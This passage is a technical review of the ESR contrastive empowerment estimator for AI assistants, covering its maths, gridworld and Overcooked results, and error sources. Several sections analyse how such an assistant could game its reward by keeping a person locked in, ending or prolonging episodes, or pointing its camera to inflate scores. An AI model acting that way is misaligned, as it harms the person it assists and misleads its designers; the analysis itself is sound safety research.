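ESR uses the random look-ahead described earlier, which stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, so the number of steps follows a *geometric distribution*. With $\gamma=0.9$, the average draw is 10 steps, just over half the draws are 7 steps or fewer, and about a tenth are more than 22. Sampling is easy, as Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. A program draws a number and looks up the state that came that many steps later in the record.

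The *successor representation* of the present state, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, lists the probability that this sampled future will be each possible state. For example, if someone walks along a row of cells, one cell per step, and $\gamma=0.5$, the list is 0.5 for the next cell, 0.25 for the one after it, 0.125 for the third, and so on. These probabilities depend on the person's behaviour as well as their surroundings, so someone who walked differently would have a different list. A program can write out the whole list for a small grid but not for camera images, which have too many possible states. ESR therefore learns only how much more likely one future is than another, without computing the list.

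The quantity it needs is the log-ratio

$$\ln\frac{P(s^{+}\mid s,a^{H})}{P(s^{+}\mid s)},$$

where $s$ is the present state, $a^{H}$ the person's action and $s^{+}$ the sampled future state. The ratio compares the probability of that future given the action with its probability when the action is unknown. Averaged over many moments in the same state, the logarithm is the mutual information between the action and the future.

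### The junction in nats

ESR uses natural logarithms, so its estimates are in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). The table uses the earlier example of the junction with two doors, assuming that the sampled future always falls after the person has entered a room.

| Situation | Log-ratio after choosing left | Log-ratio after choosing right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both doors open, used equally | ln(1/0.5) = 0.693 | ln(1/0.5) = 0.693 | 0.693 |
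| Both doors open, left used 90 percent of the time | ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 | ln(1/0.1) = 2.303 | 0.325 |
| Right-hand door locked | ln(1/1) = 0 | ln(1/1) = 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the average is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303. An observer learns little from a move to the left, because they expected it. In the third row, both choices end in the left-hand room, so neither makes that outcome any more likely.

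A single log-ratio can be negative. Say a person chooses each of two doors equally often, and a crowd pushes them through the wrong one a tenth of the time. The log-ratio is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 when they go through the door they chose and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 when they are pushed through the other. The average over samples is 0.368 nats, or the 0.53 bits given earlier.

The random look-ahead also lowers the estimate when actions take time to have an effect. Suppose the person is still at the junction for the first two steps, whichever door they choose. With $\gamma=0.9$, 19 percent of the sampled futures fall in those two steps and score zero. The first row's average then drops to 0.56 nats, although the person can still choose either room.

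### Three encoders and a matching game

ESR learns three *encoders*, which are neural networks that turn their input into a list of numbers (100 numbers, in the experiments):

- $\phi(s,a^{R},a^{H})$ encodes the present state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
- $\phi'(s,a^{R})$ encodes the present state and the assistant's action, but not the person's.
- $\psi(g)$ encodes a possible future state $g$.

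The program scores how well a moment and a future go together by multiplying their two lists entry by entry and adding the results (the inner product).

The encoders learn through a matching game called InfoNCE, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). The program takes $N$ moments from the record and one real future for each, then adjusts the encoders so that true pairs score higher than mismatched ones. If $x_i$ is the code for moment $i$ and $y_i$ the code for its real future, training maximises

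$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_i\cdot y_j}}+\ln\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j\cdot y_i}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability the networks assign to the right future, given one moment and all $N$ futures. The second is the probability they assign to the right moment, given one future and all $N$ moments. With two candidates, if the true pair scores 2 and the other scores 0, the true pair's probability is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88 percent. ESR uses this matching game twice, once with $\phi$ and $\psi$ and once with $\phi'$ and $\psi$, so both versions share $\psi$, the encoder for futures.

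Training in both directions (the "symmetrised" loss) matters because it limits what the networks can add to the scores without changing their answers. If they only had to pick a future for a given moment, they could add any number to all the scores for that moment, as Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. That number could differ for every state and action, and an assistant rewarded with these scores might increase it instead of the person's influence. If the networks only had to pick a moment for a given future, they could add a number that depends only on the future. When they have to do both, they can only add a number that is the same for every pair.

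### Subtracting the scores

For perfectly trained encoders, the two scores are therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
\phi(s,a^{R},a^{H})\cdot\psi(g)&=\ln P(g\mid s,a^{R},a^{H})-\ln P(g)-\ln C_1,\\
\phi'(s,a^{R})\cdot\psi(g)&=\ln P(g\mid s,a^{R})-\ln P(g)-\ln C_2.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $P(g)$ is how often $g$ turns up as a future anywhere in the data, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the unknown constants that training leaves free. Both games draw their mismatched futures from the same record, so $\ln P(g)$ is the same in both lines. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels it:

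$$\begin{aligned}
(\phi-\phi')\cdot\psi(g)&=\ln P(g\mid s,a^{R},a^{H})-\ln P(g\mid s,a^{R})-\ln C_1+\ln C_2\\
&=\ln\frac{P(g\mid s,a^{R},a^{H})}{P(g\mid s,a^{R})}+\ln\frac{C_2}{C_1}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first term is the log-ratio, now with the assistant's action known in both halves, and the second is a constant.

Suppose the junction is in a building with 100 rooms that turn up equally often in the data, and set both constants to 1. For a person who goes left, the first score is ln(1/0.01) = 4.605. The second score ignores the action, so the left-hand room has a probability of one half and the score is ln(0.5/0.01) = 3.912. The difference is 0.693, as in the table. Because the estimate is a small difference between two larger numbers, it is sensitive to errors in either of them. A 5 percent error in the first score would change the estimate by a third.

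Learning the log-ratio in one step would avoid this, but the mismatched futures would have to come from other visits to the same state. In a large environment, a state may never occur twice.

InfoNCE also gives a direct estimate of mutual information, based on how well the networks pick out the true match from a set of candidates. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) notes that this estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates. Ryu and colleagues show that it is too low even when the true value is within that limit. If the true value is 2 bits, the direct estimate is at most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 with 64. ESR avoids the limit by using the scores themselves, but these include an unknown constant. Ryu and colleagues regard InfoNCE scores as unfit for calculating mutual information because of this constant. Their objection applies to any claim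 that a person has, say, 0.3 nats of control, but it matters less for an assistant that only compares one situation with another.

### The training loop

The assistant repeats four steps:

1. It acts alongside the person and stores the states and both agents' actions in a memory called a replay buffer.
2. It draws moments from the buffer, pairs each with a state a geometrically distributed number of steps later, and updates the three encoders with the two matching games.
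3. It computes a reward for each moment, $r=\big(\phi(s,a^{R},a^{H})-\phi'(s,a^{R})\big)\cdot\psi(g)$, where $g$ is the sampled future.
4. It updates its own policy by reinforcement learning, so as to collect as much of this reward as possible over time.

Myers and colleagues use soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, for the last step. The assistant never needs a formula for the person's policy, because the stored actions are samples from it. In some of their experiments, the simulated person and the assistant learn at the same time.

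Individual rewards are noisy. At the junction with the 90/10 habit, the assistant would receive 0.105 nine times out of ten and 2.303 otherwise, even though the building had not changed. Reinforcement learning averages out this noise, but it needs more experience as a result.

### Three variations

Both $\phi$ and $\phi'$ receive the assistant's current action, although the definition of effective empowerment that ESR starts from doesn't involve it. Myers and colleagues tested a version without this input in a gridworld where the assistant moves blocks for a simulated person. That version learned much worse, and the gap was greatest with many blocks. They suggest that knowing the assistant's action removes noise from the estimate and makes true futures easier to pick out. This is plausible, since pushing a block changes where the person can go, whatever the person does.

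Including the assistant's current action also changes what ESR measures and could hide a failure. Suppose the person opens the doors with two buttons, and the assistant decides at random whether to swap their wires at the moment the person presses one. The person has no control over which door opens, so their effective empowerment is zero. But once it is known whether the wires were swapped, the button determines which door opens, so ESR gives the full 0.693 nats. The assistant would therefore gain nothing by leaving the wires alone. The problem is limited to the assistant's current action, because its later random actions count as noise whether or not the current action is included.

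Another variation made the assistant greedy. It chose whichever action brought the most immediate reward instead of planning with a discount factor of 0.9, although its estimate still looked several steps ahead. This assistant did far worse, presumably for the same reason that Franzmeyer and colleagues' assistants failed to reach the switch when their discount factor was low.

Myers and colleagues also tried to remove the noise that comes from sampling a single future. They assumed that the codes $\psi(g)$ follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread in every direction. The average reward then has a formula that doesn't require a sampled future:

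$$C_1\,e^{\|\phi\|^2/2}\,(\phi-\phi')\cdot\phi.$$

They found this version less effective and attribute the result to the extra structure it requires of the codes. The junction suggests that this structure is hard to achieve because the assumption fails where the person's action makes a difference. Under the assumption, the futures that follow any given input also form a bell curve, centred on that input's code. One bell curve may fit the futures of a person who has gone left. But $\phi'$ has to describe someone who may have gone either way, and their futures form two separate clusters, which a single bell curve of the same width can't match.

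Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) avoid this conflict in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, which estimates an agent's own empowerment. They use one bell curve for each way the agent might behave, then average the curves explicitly to describe an agent whose behaviour is unknown.

### The geometric picture

If the person can end up in one of three rooms, any forecast of where they will be can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one room, and the middle represents equal chances of all three. Each action the person could take leads to one forecast, and so to one point. The average of these points, weighted by how often the person takes each action, is the forecast of an observer who doesn't know the action.

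An assistant brings two points together when it locks a door and moves them apart when it pushes a block out of the way. Unlike the variance estimate, the distance between points does not depend on physical distance. By this measure, two rooms on either side of a wall are as far apart as two at opposite ends of the building, as long as the state description distinguishes them.

The measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$, and mutual information is the average divergence of the points from their centre:

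$$I(A;S^{+}\mid s)=\sum_{a}\pi_H(a\mid s)\,D\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

In Remark 3.1 of their paper, Myers and colleagues instead equate mutual information with the largest of these divergences, which is correct only when the mutual information is at its maximum. With the 90/10 habit, the largest divergence is 2.303 nats, about seven times the mutual information. If the person goes right only once in a hundred times, the largest divergence rises to 4.6 nats, while the mutual information falls to 0.056. Taken literally, the remark implies that the person gains influence as they use one of their options less.

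Ji and colleagues, whose paper on the geometry of empowerment shares three authors with the ESR paper, prove that when the mutual information is at its maximum, every action in use leads to a forecast equally far from the centre. If one action led to a more distant forecast than the others, choosing it more often would raise the mutual information, so it couldn't yet be at its maximum. The result also means that potential empowerment is the radius of the smallest "ball" that contains every forecast the person could bring about.

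The error affects how Myers and colleagues interpret their objective but not ESR's training, which averages log-ratios over what the person actually does. They describe the assistant as enlarging the shape that the points span. That shape doesn't depend on the person's habits, so their description fits potential empowerment better than the effective empowerment that ESR estimates.

### When the constant matters

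Myers and colleagues argue that the constant $c=\ln(C_2/C_1)$ doesn't change which policy is best for the assistant. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the total reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}(\ell_t+c)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\ell_t+c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio at step $t$. If every episode has the same length, the last term is the same whatever the assistant does, and the argument is correct. If the assistant can influence when the episode ends, the last term depends on its behaviour and the argument fails.

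Suppose an episode ends when the person leaves the building, and nothing after that earns any reward. The assistant can keep the person locked in, which earns 0 nats at every step, or open the doors, which lets the person make one choice worth 0.693 nats and leave. Opening the doors is better unless a constant is added to the reward at each step. With $c=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, opening them earns 1.19, while keeping the person locked in indefinitely earns 0.5/(1−0.9) = 5. A negative constant has the opposite effect. If the person would go on having 0.325 nats of influence at every step, continuing the episode is worth 3.25. With $c=-0.5$, it appears to be worth −1.75, so an assistant that could end the episode at once would do so.

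This problem is inferred from the formula, and Myers and colleagues did not observe it. But the matching game doesn't prevent it, because adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities in the game unchanged. The constant could even drift during training, and it makes progress harder to judge. In a small gridworld, Myers and colleagues found that the estimated mutual information soon became positive and stayed positive. True mutual information can't be negative, but an estimate with an unknown constant can have either sign, so a positive estimate alone doesn't show that the person has any influence.

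A designer can remedy this by making all training episodes equally long, or by estimating the constants and subtracting them. When the scores are correct, the average of $e^{\phi\cdot\psi(g)}$ over randomly drawn futures is $1/C_1$, and *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) describes this kind of correction using extra mismatched pairs. Changing the matching game can also fix the scale. Eysenbach and colleagues train the networks to classify each pair separately as true or false, so the ideal score is the log-ratio with no free constant. Ryu and colleagues keep the list of candidates but add cases in which none is correct, so relative scores alone are no longer enough. This greatly reduced the error in their estimates of mutual information.

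Even with a perfect estimate, the assistant would have an incentive to delay the end of the task, because it receives a positive reward for every additional step in which the person has some influence. The Lunar Lander copilot had a similar incentive to hover.

### What must hold in use

ESR requires the assistant to observe the person's actions, which Myers and colleagues list among its main limitations. A joystick records every action, but an assistant watching a kitchen through a camera has to infer whether a person is reaching for a cup or only stretching. Mistakes lower the estimate. If a person uses two doors equally often and the assistant records the wrong door a tenth of the time, the estimate falls from 0.693 to 0.368 nats, the same as if a crowd pushed the person through the wrong door that often. Actions and futures can also be linked without one causing the other, for instance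 through a goal that the state description leaves out.

The data must also reflect how both agents behave now, because the encoders learn what tends to follow an action under the policies that generated the data. Suppose the assistant used to lock the right-hand door after the person had set off towards it, but has since stopped. If half the buffer dates from before the change, half of the recorded attempts to go right end in the left-hand room. For a person who uses both doors equally, the estimate is then 0.216 nats, while the true value is now 0.693. A designer can limit this error by discarding old data, but the assistant then has to keep learning by trial and error around a real person.

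Learning from old recordings would be safer. Successor representations may make this possible, because the look-ahead either stops at the next state or continues from there. This lets a program build long-range predictions from single recorded steps, even if a different policy produced them. Garg and colleagues used this property to estimate, from recordings alone, the greatest empowerment a simulated robot could achieve. They also tested a contrastive estimator that, like ESR, measures the information between a recorded action and the future, but its maps of empowerment were noisy and captured only the coarser trends. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) approximates successor representations without using mismatched pairs or building predictions step by step, though for imitation learning rather than assistance. None of these methods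 fully solves the assistant's problem, because a recording made with the old assistant can't show how the person would respond to a new one.

ESR also needs enough data to prevent the encoders from memorising it. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a similar classifier to recognise which skill an agent was using. In tasks with continuous movement, the classifier overfitted badly to the starting state, and they got better results with a measure that doesn't hold the starting state fixed. ESR can't easily do the same, because a person's action often reveals where they are. If someone always turns left at one corner and right at another, their turns carry information about their location even when those turns don't influence where they end up.

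ESR assumes that the person and the assistant share one description of the state. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit this. For example, a robot could earn a high reward while the doors stay locked by pointing its camera at the person's hands, where every movement has a visible result. Fixing the camera would prevent this, but the designer still has to choose which parts of the scene count as the future. *Scaling Empowered Agents* scored an agent in the survival game Crafter only on what it carried, because otherwise the agent could have raised its score by controlling its own hunger or injuries. A designer could limit what $\psi$ receives in the same way, so that a person's influence over a row of useless switches would not count.

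## How the contrastive estimator performed in assistance tests

Myers and colleagues tested ESR on a harder version of the block gridworld that Du and colleagues built for AvE, and on the cooking game Overcooked. Every test used a simulated person. They measured performance by the reward earned in the task, which the ESR assistant never received during training.

### More blocks in the gridworld

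Myers and colleagues added versions with 5, 7 and 10 blocks to the original two-block task and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. Ten blocks cover 40 percent of a five-by-five grid, so the person may have no route to the goal until the assistant makes one.

With two blocks, ESR and AvE finished with about the same reward, but ESR learned more slowly. This is probably because ESR's reward is not informative until its encoders have had some training, whereas AvE can use its simulator from the first step. With more blocks, ESR earned significantly more than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Training also took longer with more blocks. Myers and colleagues plot about 250,000 steps for two blocks and 1.5 million for ten.

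Myers and colleagues also compared ESR with two assistants that try to work out what the person wants. One was Du and colleagues' goal-inference assistant, which had a model of how the world responds to actions. Myers and colleagues don't report which list of candidate goals this assistant used, although its success in Du and colleagues' original task depended heavily on that list.

The other assistant, called reward inference, had to recover the reward from the person's behaviour. It used IQ-Learn, a method from 2021 that learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action, meaning the total future reward that would explain why the person chose it. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the reward for the action itself:

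$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s').$$

If a step has a total value of 10, the next state has a value of 9 and $\gamma=0.9$, the reward for the step itself is $10 - 0.9 \times 9 = 1.9$. An assistant can then learn to collect this inferred reward. Myers and colleagues report that all the earlier methods, including AvE, failed on every task except the one with two blocks.

Acting at random works better here than one might expect. Suppose one of ten blocks covers the goal. A random assistant picks that block a tenth of the time, and if half the directions are open, it uncovers the goal after about 20 steps on average. An assistant that has settled on the highest-scoring arrangement may never move that block. This would explain why AvE did worse than the random assistant, though Myers and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

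### Three kitchens

In Overcooked, two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then dish it up and serve it. The simulated person was a neural network trained to copy recorded human play (behavioural cloning). The assistant controlled the other cook and could move ingredients and dishes around the kitchen.

Coordination Ring is a ring-shaped kitchen where the cooks can easily block each other. Myers and colleagues describe an ESR assistant that waited for the person to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. They interpret this as following the person's lead, which gives the person's actions more effect. Filling the other pot might have produced a soup sooner, so the example may also show a conflict between the person's influence and the team's score.

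They give no such example for the other two kitchens. Cramped Room is a small shared space, and *OvercookedV2* (2025) notes that either cook can do every step there, so the main difficulty is moving around each other. In the standard version of Asymmetric Advantages, counters and pots separate the cooks. Each can reach everything needed to make a soup, but one is closer to the onions and the other to the serving hatch.

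| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 ± 5.4 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 ± 0.7 | 6.0 ± 0.2 | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 ± 4.1 | 39.2 ± 0.4 | 5.1 ± 1.3 | 69.3 |

The results average 15 seeds in Cramped Room and 5 in Coordination Ring. Myers and colleagues give no number for Asymmetric Advantages.

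### How large the gain is

ESR had the highest score in every kitchen. In Cramped Room, it scored almost 18 times as high as AvE but only 32 percent higher than the random assistant. It beat the random assistant by 21 percent in Asymmetric Advantages and 40 percent in Coordination Ring.

An Overcooked team usually gets 20 points for each soup it serves (*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, 2025). If Myers and colleagues used the same scoring, which they don't state, replacing the random assistant with ESR added about 1.1 soups per game in Cramped Room, 0.6 in Asymmetric Advantages, and 0.12 in Coordination Ring, or one extra soup every eight games. This last gain, 40 percent, was the largest in relative terms but the smallest in soups, because the team rarely served any.

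These gains are probably not due to chance. If the figures after the ± signs are standard errors, as in the gridworld charts, ESR's lead over random is 2.4, 3.4 and 5.4 standard errors in the three kitchens, in table order. The evidence is weakest in Asymmetric Advantages. The random assistant's scores have no error figures.

The random assistant beat AvE in all three kitchens and reward inference in two. In Coordination Ring, all three assistants scored within about half a point of one another, a difference too small to matter, so the results there show only that neither trained baseline helped. AvE did clearly worse than the random assistant in the other two kitchens. So did reward inference in Cramped Room, where the team scored 43 percent less than with the random assistant.

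A baseline that loses to random behaviour provides little information about how good its competitor is. The baseline may have had the wrong objective, or the right objective and poor settings. Franzmeyer and colleagues showed in their grids that AvE is particularly sensitive to its horizon. Myers and colleagues give their settings only in the published code and report no search over AvE's horizon, so we can't tell from the table whether the method is flawed or the horizon was poorly chosen. Reward inference scored almost the same with every seed, which suggests that it failed consistently rather than because of a few unlucky runs.

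The table also lacks an upper limit for comparison, such as the result of an assistant trained on the true score, which would show how much help was possible. ESR would have achieved 72 percent of the possible improvement over random in Cramped Room if that assistant earned 100, but only 17 percent if it earned 200.

### Assistants that get in the way

The tests also lack a comparison with an assistant that stands still in a corner. The random assistant wanders into the person's path, so ESR could outscore it partly by keeping out of the way. In Cramped Room, where the person can make soup alone, a motionless assistant in a good spot might score well. The waiting in Coordination Ring suggests that ESR learned more than to keep out of the way, but we can't tell from one example how much of the gain came from cooperation.

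In Cramped Room, the AvE assistant probably obstructed the cooking, because the same simulated person scored 5.1 with it and 69.3 with a partner that acted at random. The AvE assistant could have stopped in front of the pot or the serving hatch and stayed there for the rest of the game, whereas a random partner would soon move on. The simulated person is a network that copies human moves, so it may also have kept walking into an obstacle that a real person would go around.

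In Asymmetric Advantages, the cooks can't block each other's path, but the AvE assistant still scored 38 percent below a random one, so obstruction of this kind can't explain the result. The AvE assistant must have either contributed less than the random one, which occasionally drops an onion in a pot, or interfered through the pots that both cooks share.

Trained Overcooked agents often behave badly with partners they aren't used to. *OvercookedV2* describes agents that stood in corners, or kept putting down and picking up the same onion, when a human player merely left plates on several counters. This happened even in Cramped Room. ESR's results come from play with a simulated person whose habits the assistant had plenty of time to learn, so they don't show whether ESR would avoid the same problem with a real person. Myers and colleagues list the lack of real users as a limitation.

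### An accurate estimate or a useful reward

The rewards in the gridworld experiment measure whether training an assistant on ESR's empowerment estimate helps the simulated person. Myers and colleagues present the experiment as a test of a different claim, that ESR estimates empowerment effectively, and take its higher rewards as support.

Either claim could be true without the other. An estimate that was double the true value in every state would favour the same policy as a correct one, so task rewards would not reveal the error. Conversely, an assistant with a perfect estimate of effective empowerment would still score higher by locking the favourite exit of the creature of habit described earlier. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues studied agents that increase their own empowerment, and measured behaviour separately because high mutual information doesn't guarantee that an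 agent does anything meaningful. In one of their tests, a simulated ant scored highly by making small movements that the classifier had learned to recognise.

Myers and colleagues examined the estimate itself only briefly. They observed that it became positive, and they compared two situations in a grid with ten blocks, using codes of 3 numbers instead of the usual 100. The objective was correctly higher when the person could reach the goal than when the person was trapped, but an estimator could get this comparison right and still be wrong about most other states.

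A direct test would compare ESR's estimates with exact values in a small grid. The tester would freeze both policies and use the known rules of the grid to write down $P$, the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step. A second matrix, $P_a$, would hold the same probabilities when the person's first action is $a$. The exact distribution of the future state is then

$$M_a=(1-\gamma)\,P_a\,(\mathrm{Id}-\gamma P)^{-1},$$

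where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix and the inverse adds up all the later steps. Row $s$ of $M_a$ is the forecast that follows action $a$ in state $s$. The average divergence of these forecasts from their centre, by the formula given earlier, is the person's influence $I(s)$.

The tester would average ESR's estimate over many sampled futures in each state and plot it against $I(s)$. A state in which the person can't move would reveal the unknown constant from ESR's training, because every action has the same result there and the true value is zero. After subtracting that constant, the tester could check both the order of the states and the size of the differences between them. An assistant needs the sizes too, because it may have to weigh a small, certain gain against a large, unlikely one. The tester should also repeat the calculation with the assistant's current action known, because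 ESR's encoders receive that action.

Exact values are easy to calculate with few blocks and difficult with many. For a fixed goal, a five-by-five grid has 6,900 possible arrangements of the person and two identical blocks, about a million with five blocks, and about 49 million with ten. Exact values are therefore easiest to calculate in the version where ESR had no advantage over AvE, although a tester could still calculate them for selected states in versions with more blocks.

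### What later work has checked

The closest thing to such a test used a related estimator for language models. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 between contrastive estimates and directly calculated values in two text games. However, they calculated the direct values by counting recorded moves, which exaggerates influence when data are scarce. If a person's four equally likely actions had no effect on which of 25 equally likely states came next, counts from 200 recorded visits would still show about 0.2 nats of influence by chance. Using probabilities from the game's rules would avoid this error.

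The noisy maps that Garg and colleagues got from a similar estimator are harder to interpret because they had no exact values for comparison. They judged the maps by eye, expecting high values at maze junctions and low values in dead ends. That expectation suits a measure of the greatest control a robot could have, but this estimator measures influence under the recorded behaviour, so it could be accurate and still produce a map that looks wrong. Their own method had a similar problem when they tied it too closely to recordings in which a robot near a ball nearly always dribbled it. The estimate dropped at the ball, where the robot's potential control should have been greatest.

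Nobody appears to have independently repeated ESR's gridworld or Overcooked results. The closest setting is in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, where assistants move boxes in five-by-five grids and learn to increase a simulated user's effective empowerment. But that paper estimates effective empowerment by sampling three-step rollouts in a simulator, without contrastive encoders, so it extends the kind of task ESR was designed for without testing ESR's estimator.

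## How errors about human actions distort the estimate

Every estimator described so far relies on assumptions about which actions the person can take, how often they take each one, what each one does, and which one they have just taken. The assistant compares situations, so an error that shifts every score by about the same amount usually does little harm. The assistant does the wrong thing when an error changes which situation scores highest.

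| Error | Estimates it affects | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong frequencies | Effective empowerment and choice | Up or down |
| Wrong abilities | Any estimate that simulates the person | Up if the model overstates what the person can do, down if it understates it |
| Unseen or mislabelled actions | Estimates learned from recorded actions | Down if the mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, otherwise up or down |
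| Hidden goals and knowledge | Estimates learned from recorded actions | Often up, sometimes down |
| People who change | Any estimate that uses a fixed model or old data | Up or down |

(An estimator can also be wrong about bystanders, for instance by treating their actions as random, which a later section covers.)

### Wrong frequencies

Errors about frequency affect effective empowerment but not empowerment itself. An exact formula gives the gap between the two. Let $p$ be the person's action frequencies and $p^*$ the frequencies that achieve the capacity $C$. Let $P_p$ and $P_{p^*}$ be the distributions of outcomes that result. Then

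$$I(p)=C-D\big(P_p\,\big\|\,P_{p^*}\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here in bits. Beigi (2016), in *On the Optimality of Time Division for Broadcast Channels*, proves this on the way to a result about one transmitter with two receivers. The proof starts from an equation that holds for any $p$:

$$\sum_a p(a)\,D\big(P(\cdot\mid a)\,\big\|\,P_{p^*}\big)=I(p)+D\big(P_p\,\big\|\,P_{p^*}\big).$$

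As explained earlier, every action that the best distribution uses leads to a forecast at distance $C$ from the centre. If the person uses only those actions, the left-hand side equals $C$, and rearranging gives the formula.

At the junction where a crowd pushes people through the wrong door a tenth of the time, a person who chooses left nine times out of ten ends up in the left-hand room 82 percent of the time. The best distribution would split the outcomes evenly, and the divergence between 82/18 and 50/50 is 0.32 bits. Subtracting this from the capacity of 0.53 bits gives an effective empowerment of 0.21 bits. By the same formula, the person who takes one of four exits 97 percent of the time is 1.76 bits below capacity.

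The formula fails if the person uses an action that the best distribution leaves out. Suppose the crowd interferes only with people who stand still, and carries them into either room at random. Someone who always stands still reaches both rooms equally often, so the divergence is zero and the formula gives 1 bit. But their effective empowerment is 0, because they never vary their action. In such cases the formula gives only an upper limit on effective empowerment.

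Small errors about how often a person takes each action matter little if the person's habits are already close to the best distribution. With two reliable doors, a 60/40 split gives 0.97 bits and an even split gives 1. Such errors matter much more for people with strong habits, since a 90/10 split gives 0.47 bits and a 99/1 split gives 0.08. If an assistant's data come from a month when the person went left 99 percent of the time, but the person now goes right one time in ten, the assistant would put the value of the right-hand door at about a sixth of the correct figure.

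Assuming that the person takes each action equally often can still distort the estimate. If three of four buttons open the same door and the fourth opens another, pressing them equally often gives 0.81 bits, although the person could achieve 1 bit by pressing the fourth button half the time.

### Wrong abilities

Suppose an assistant can bring a person to either of two control panels. One panel has four buttons for four different outcomes, but the buttons are small, and 30 percent of the time the person hits one of the three wrong ones, each equally often. The other panel has two large buttons, which the person never misses. With four outcomes and a slip rate of $e$, capacity is

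$$C=2-H(e)-e\log_2 3,$$

where $H(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. At 30 percent this is 0.64 bits, compared with 1 bit for the two large buttons. A model that ignores slips gives the panels 2 bits and 1 bit, so the assistant takes the person to the worse one.

| Slip rate | Four outcomes | Two outcomes, no slips | Two outcomes, same slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
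| 10% | 1.37 bits | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 20% | 0.96 bits | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 30% | 0.64 bits | 1 bit | 0.12 bits |

To rank the panels correctly, the assistant has to know where the person slips as well as how often. The ranking changes at a slip rate of about 19 percent, so a model that includes slips but sets the rate at 15 percent still gets the order wrong. A model with the right rate also gets it wrong if it applies that rate to both panels, because the four-outcome panel then scores higher at every rate up to 63 percent, as the last column shows.

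Whether slips are random also matters. If the person always hits the button to the right of the one they want (and the first button when they want the last), capacity stays at 2 bits, because each intention still leads to its own outcome. People also correct mistakes. If the person can see that they pressed the wrong button and try once more, with the same 30 percent chance of slipping, they fail only 9 percent of the time. The four-button panel then gives 1.42 bits and is again the better one. Du and colleagues' definition, like the original one, doesn't account for such corrections, so modeling slips without corrections could make the estimate too low.

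Whether four unreliable outcomes are worse than two reliable ones also depends on the measure. If each outcome is a possible goal, Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment score with $\zeta=2$ gives 0.97 bits for the four-button panel at a 30 percent slip rate and 1 bit for the panel with two reliable outcomes. With this score, the order changes at a slip rate of 29 percent instead of 19 percent.

Listing an action the person can't take never lowers the estimated capacity, and omitting one they can take never raises it. An assistant that wrongly assumes a wheelchair user can climb stairs will overvalue a landing with three staircases. An assistant that doesn't know a person has a key will overvalue unlocking the door for them.

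### Unseen and mislabelled actions

An assistant that learns from recorded actions works with a label $\hat A$ instead of the true action $A$. If the chance of each label depends only on the true action, then the *data-processing inequality* applies:

$$I(\hat A;S^{+})\le I(A;S^{+}).$$

A standard result of information theory is that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Random labelling mistakes therefore lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. Merging different actions has the same effect, for example when a camera records both "turn the tap left" and "turn the tap right" as "touch the tap".

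Errors that only ever lower the estimate can still make it rank situations wrongly. Suppose a person has four reliable options at a kitchen counter and two in a hallway, and uses the options in each place equally often, but the camera mislabels 30 percent of the small hand movements at the counter. By the same arithmetic as for the small buttons, the counter scores 0.64 bits instead of 2, while the hallway correctly scores 1. The assistant would then favour the hallway because it can see the person better there.

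The inequality no longer holds if the outcome influences the label. Suppose a crowd pushes people through one of two doors at random, regardless of which they choose, and the software labels each person's choice by the door they went through. Every label matches its outcome, so the estimate is 1 bit when the true value is 0. Discarding unclear cases can also inflate the estimate. If the software keeps a reach for a cup in the data only when the hand ends up holding one, the failed reaches are lost and the person seems to have perfect control. The inequality applies to true probabilities, not sampled frequencies, so an estimate from a small sample can still be too high by chance.

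### Hidden goals and knowledge

A goal that lasts for some time influences many of a person's actions, so an early action can predict a later state without causing it. Suppose a person wants to go to one of two rooms, each equally often, and looks towards the right one a minute beforehand 90 percent of the time. The glance then carries 0.53 bits of information about where they will be, although forcing them to look the other way wouldn't change where they go. An estimator that treats glances as actions and doesn't know the goal would count this information as influence.

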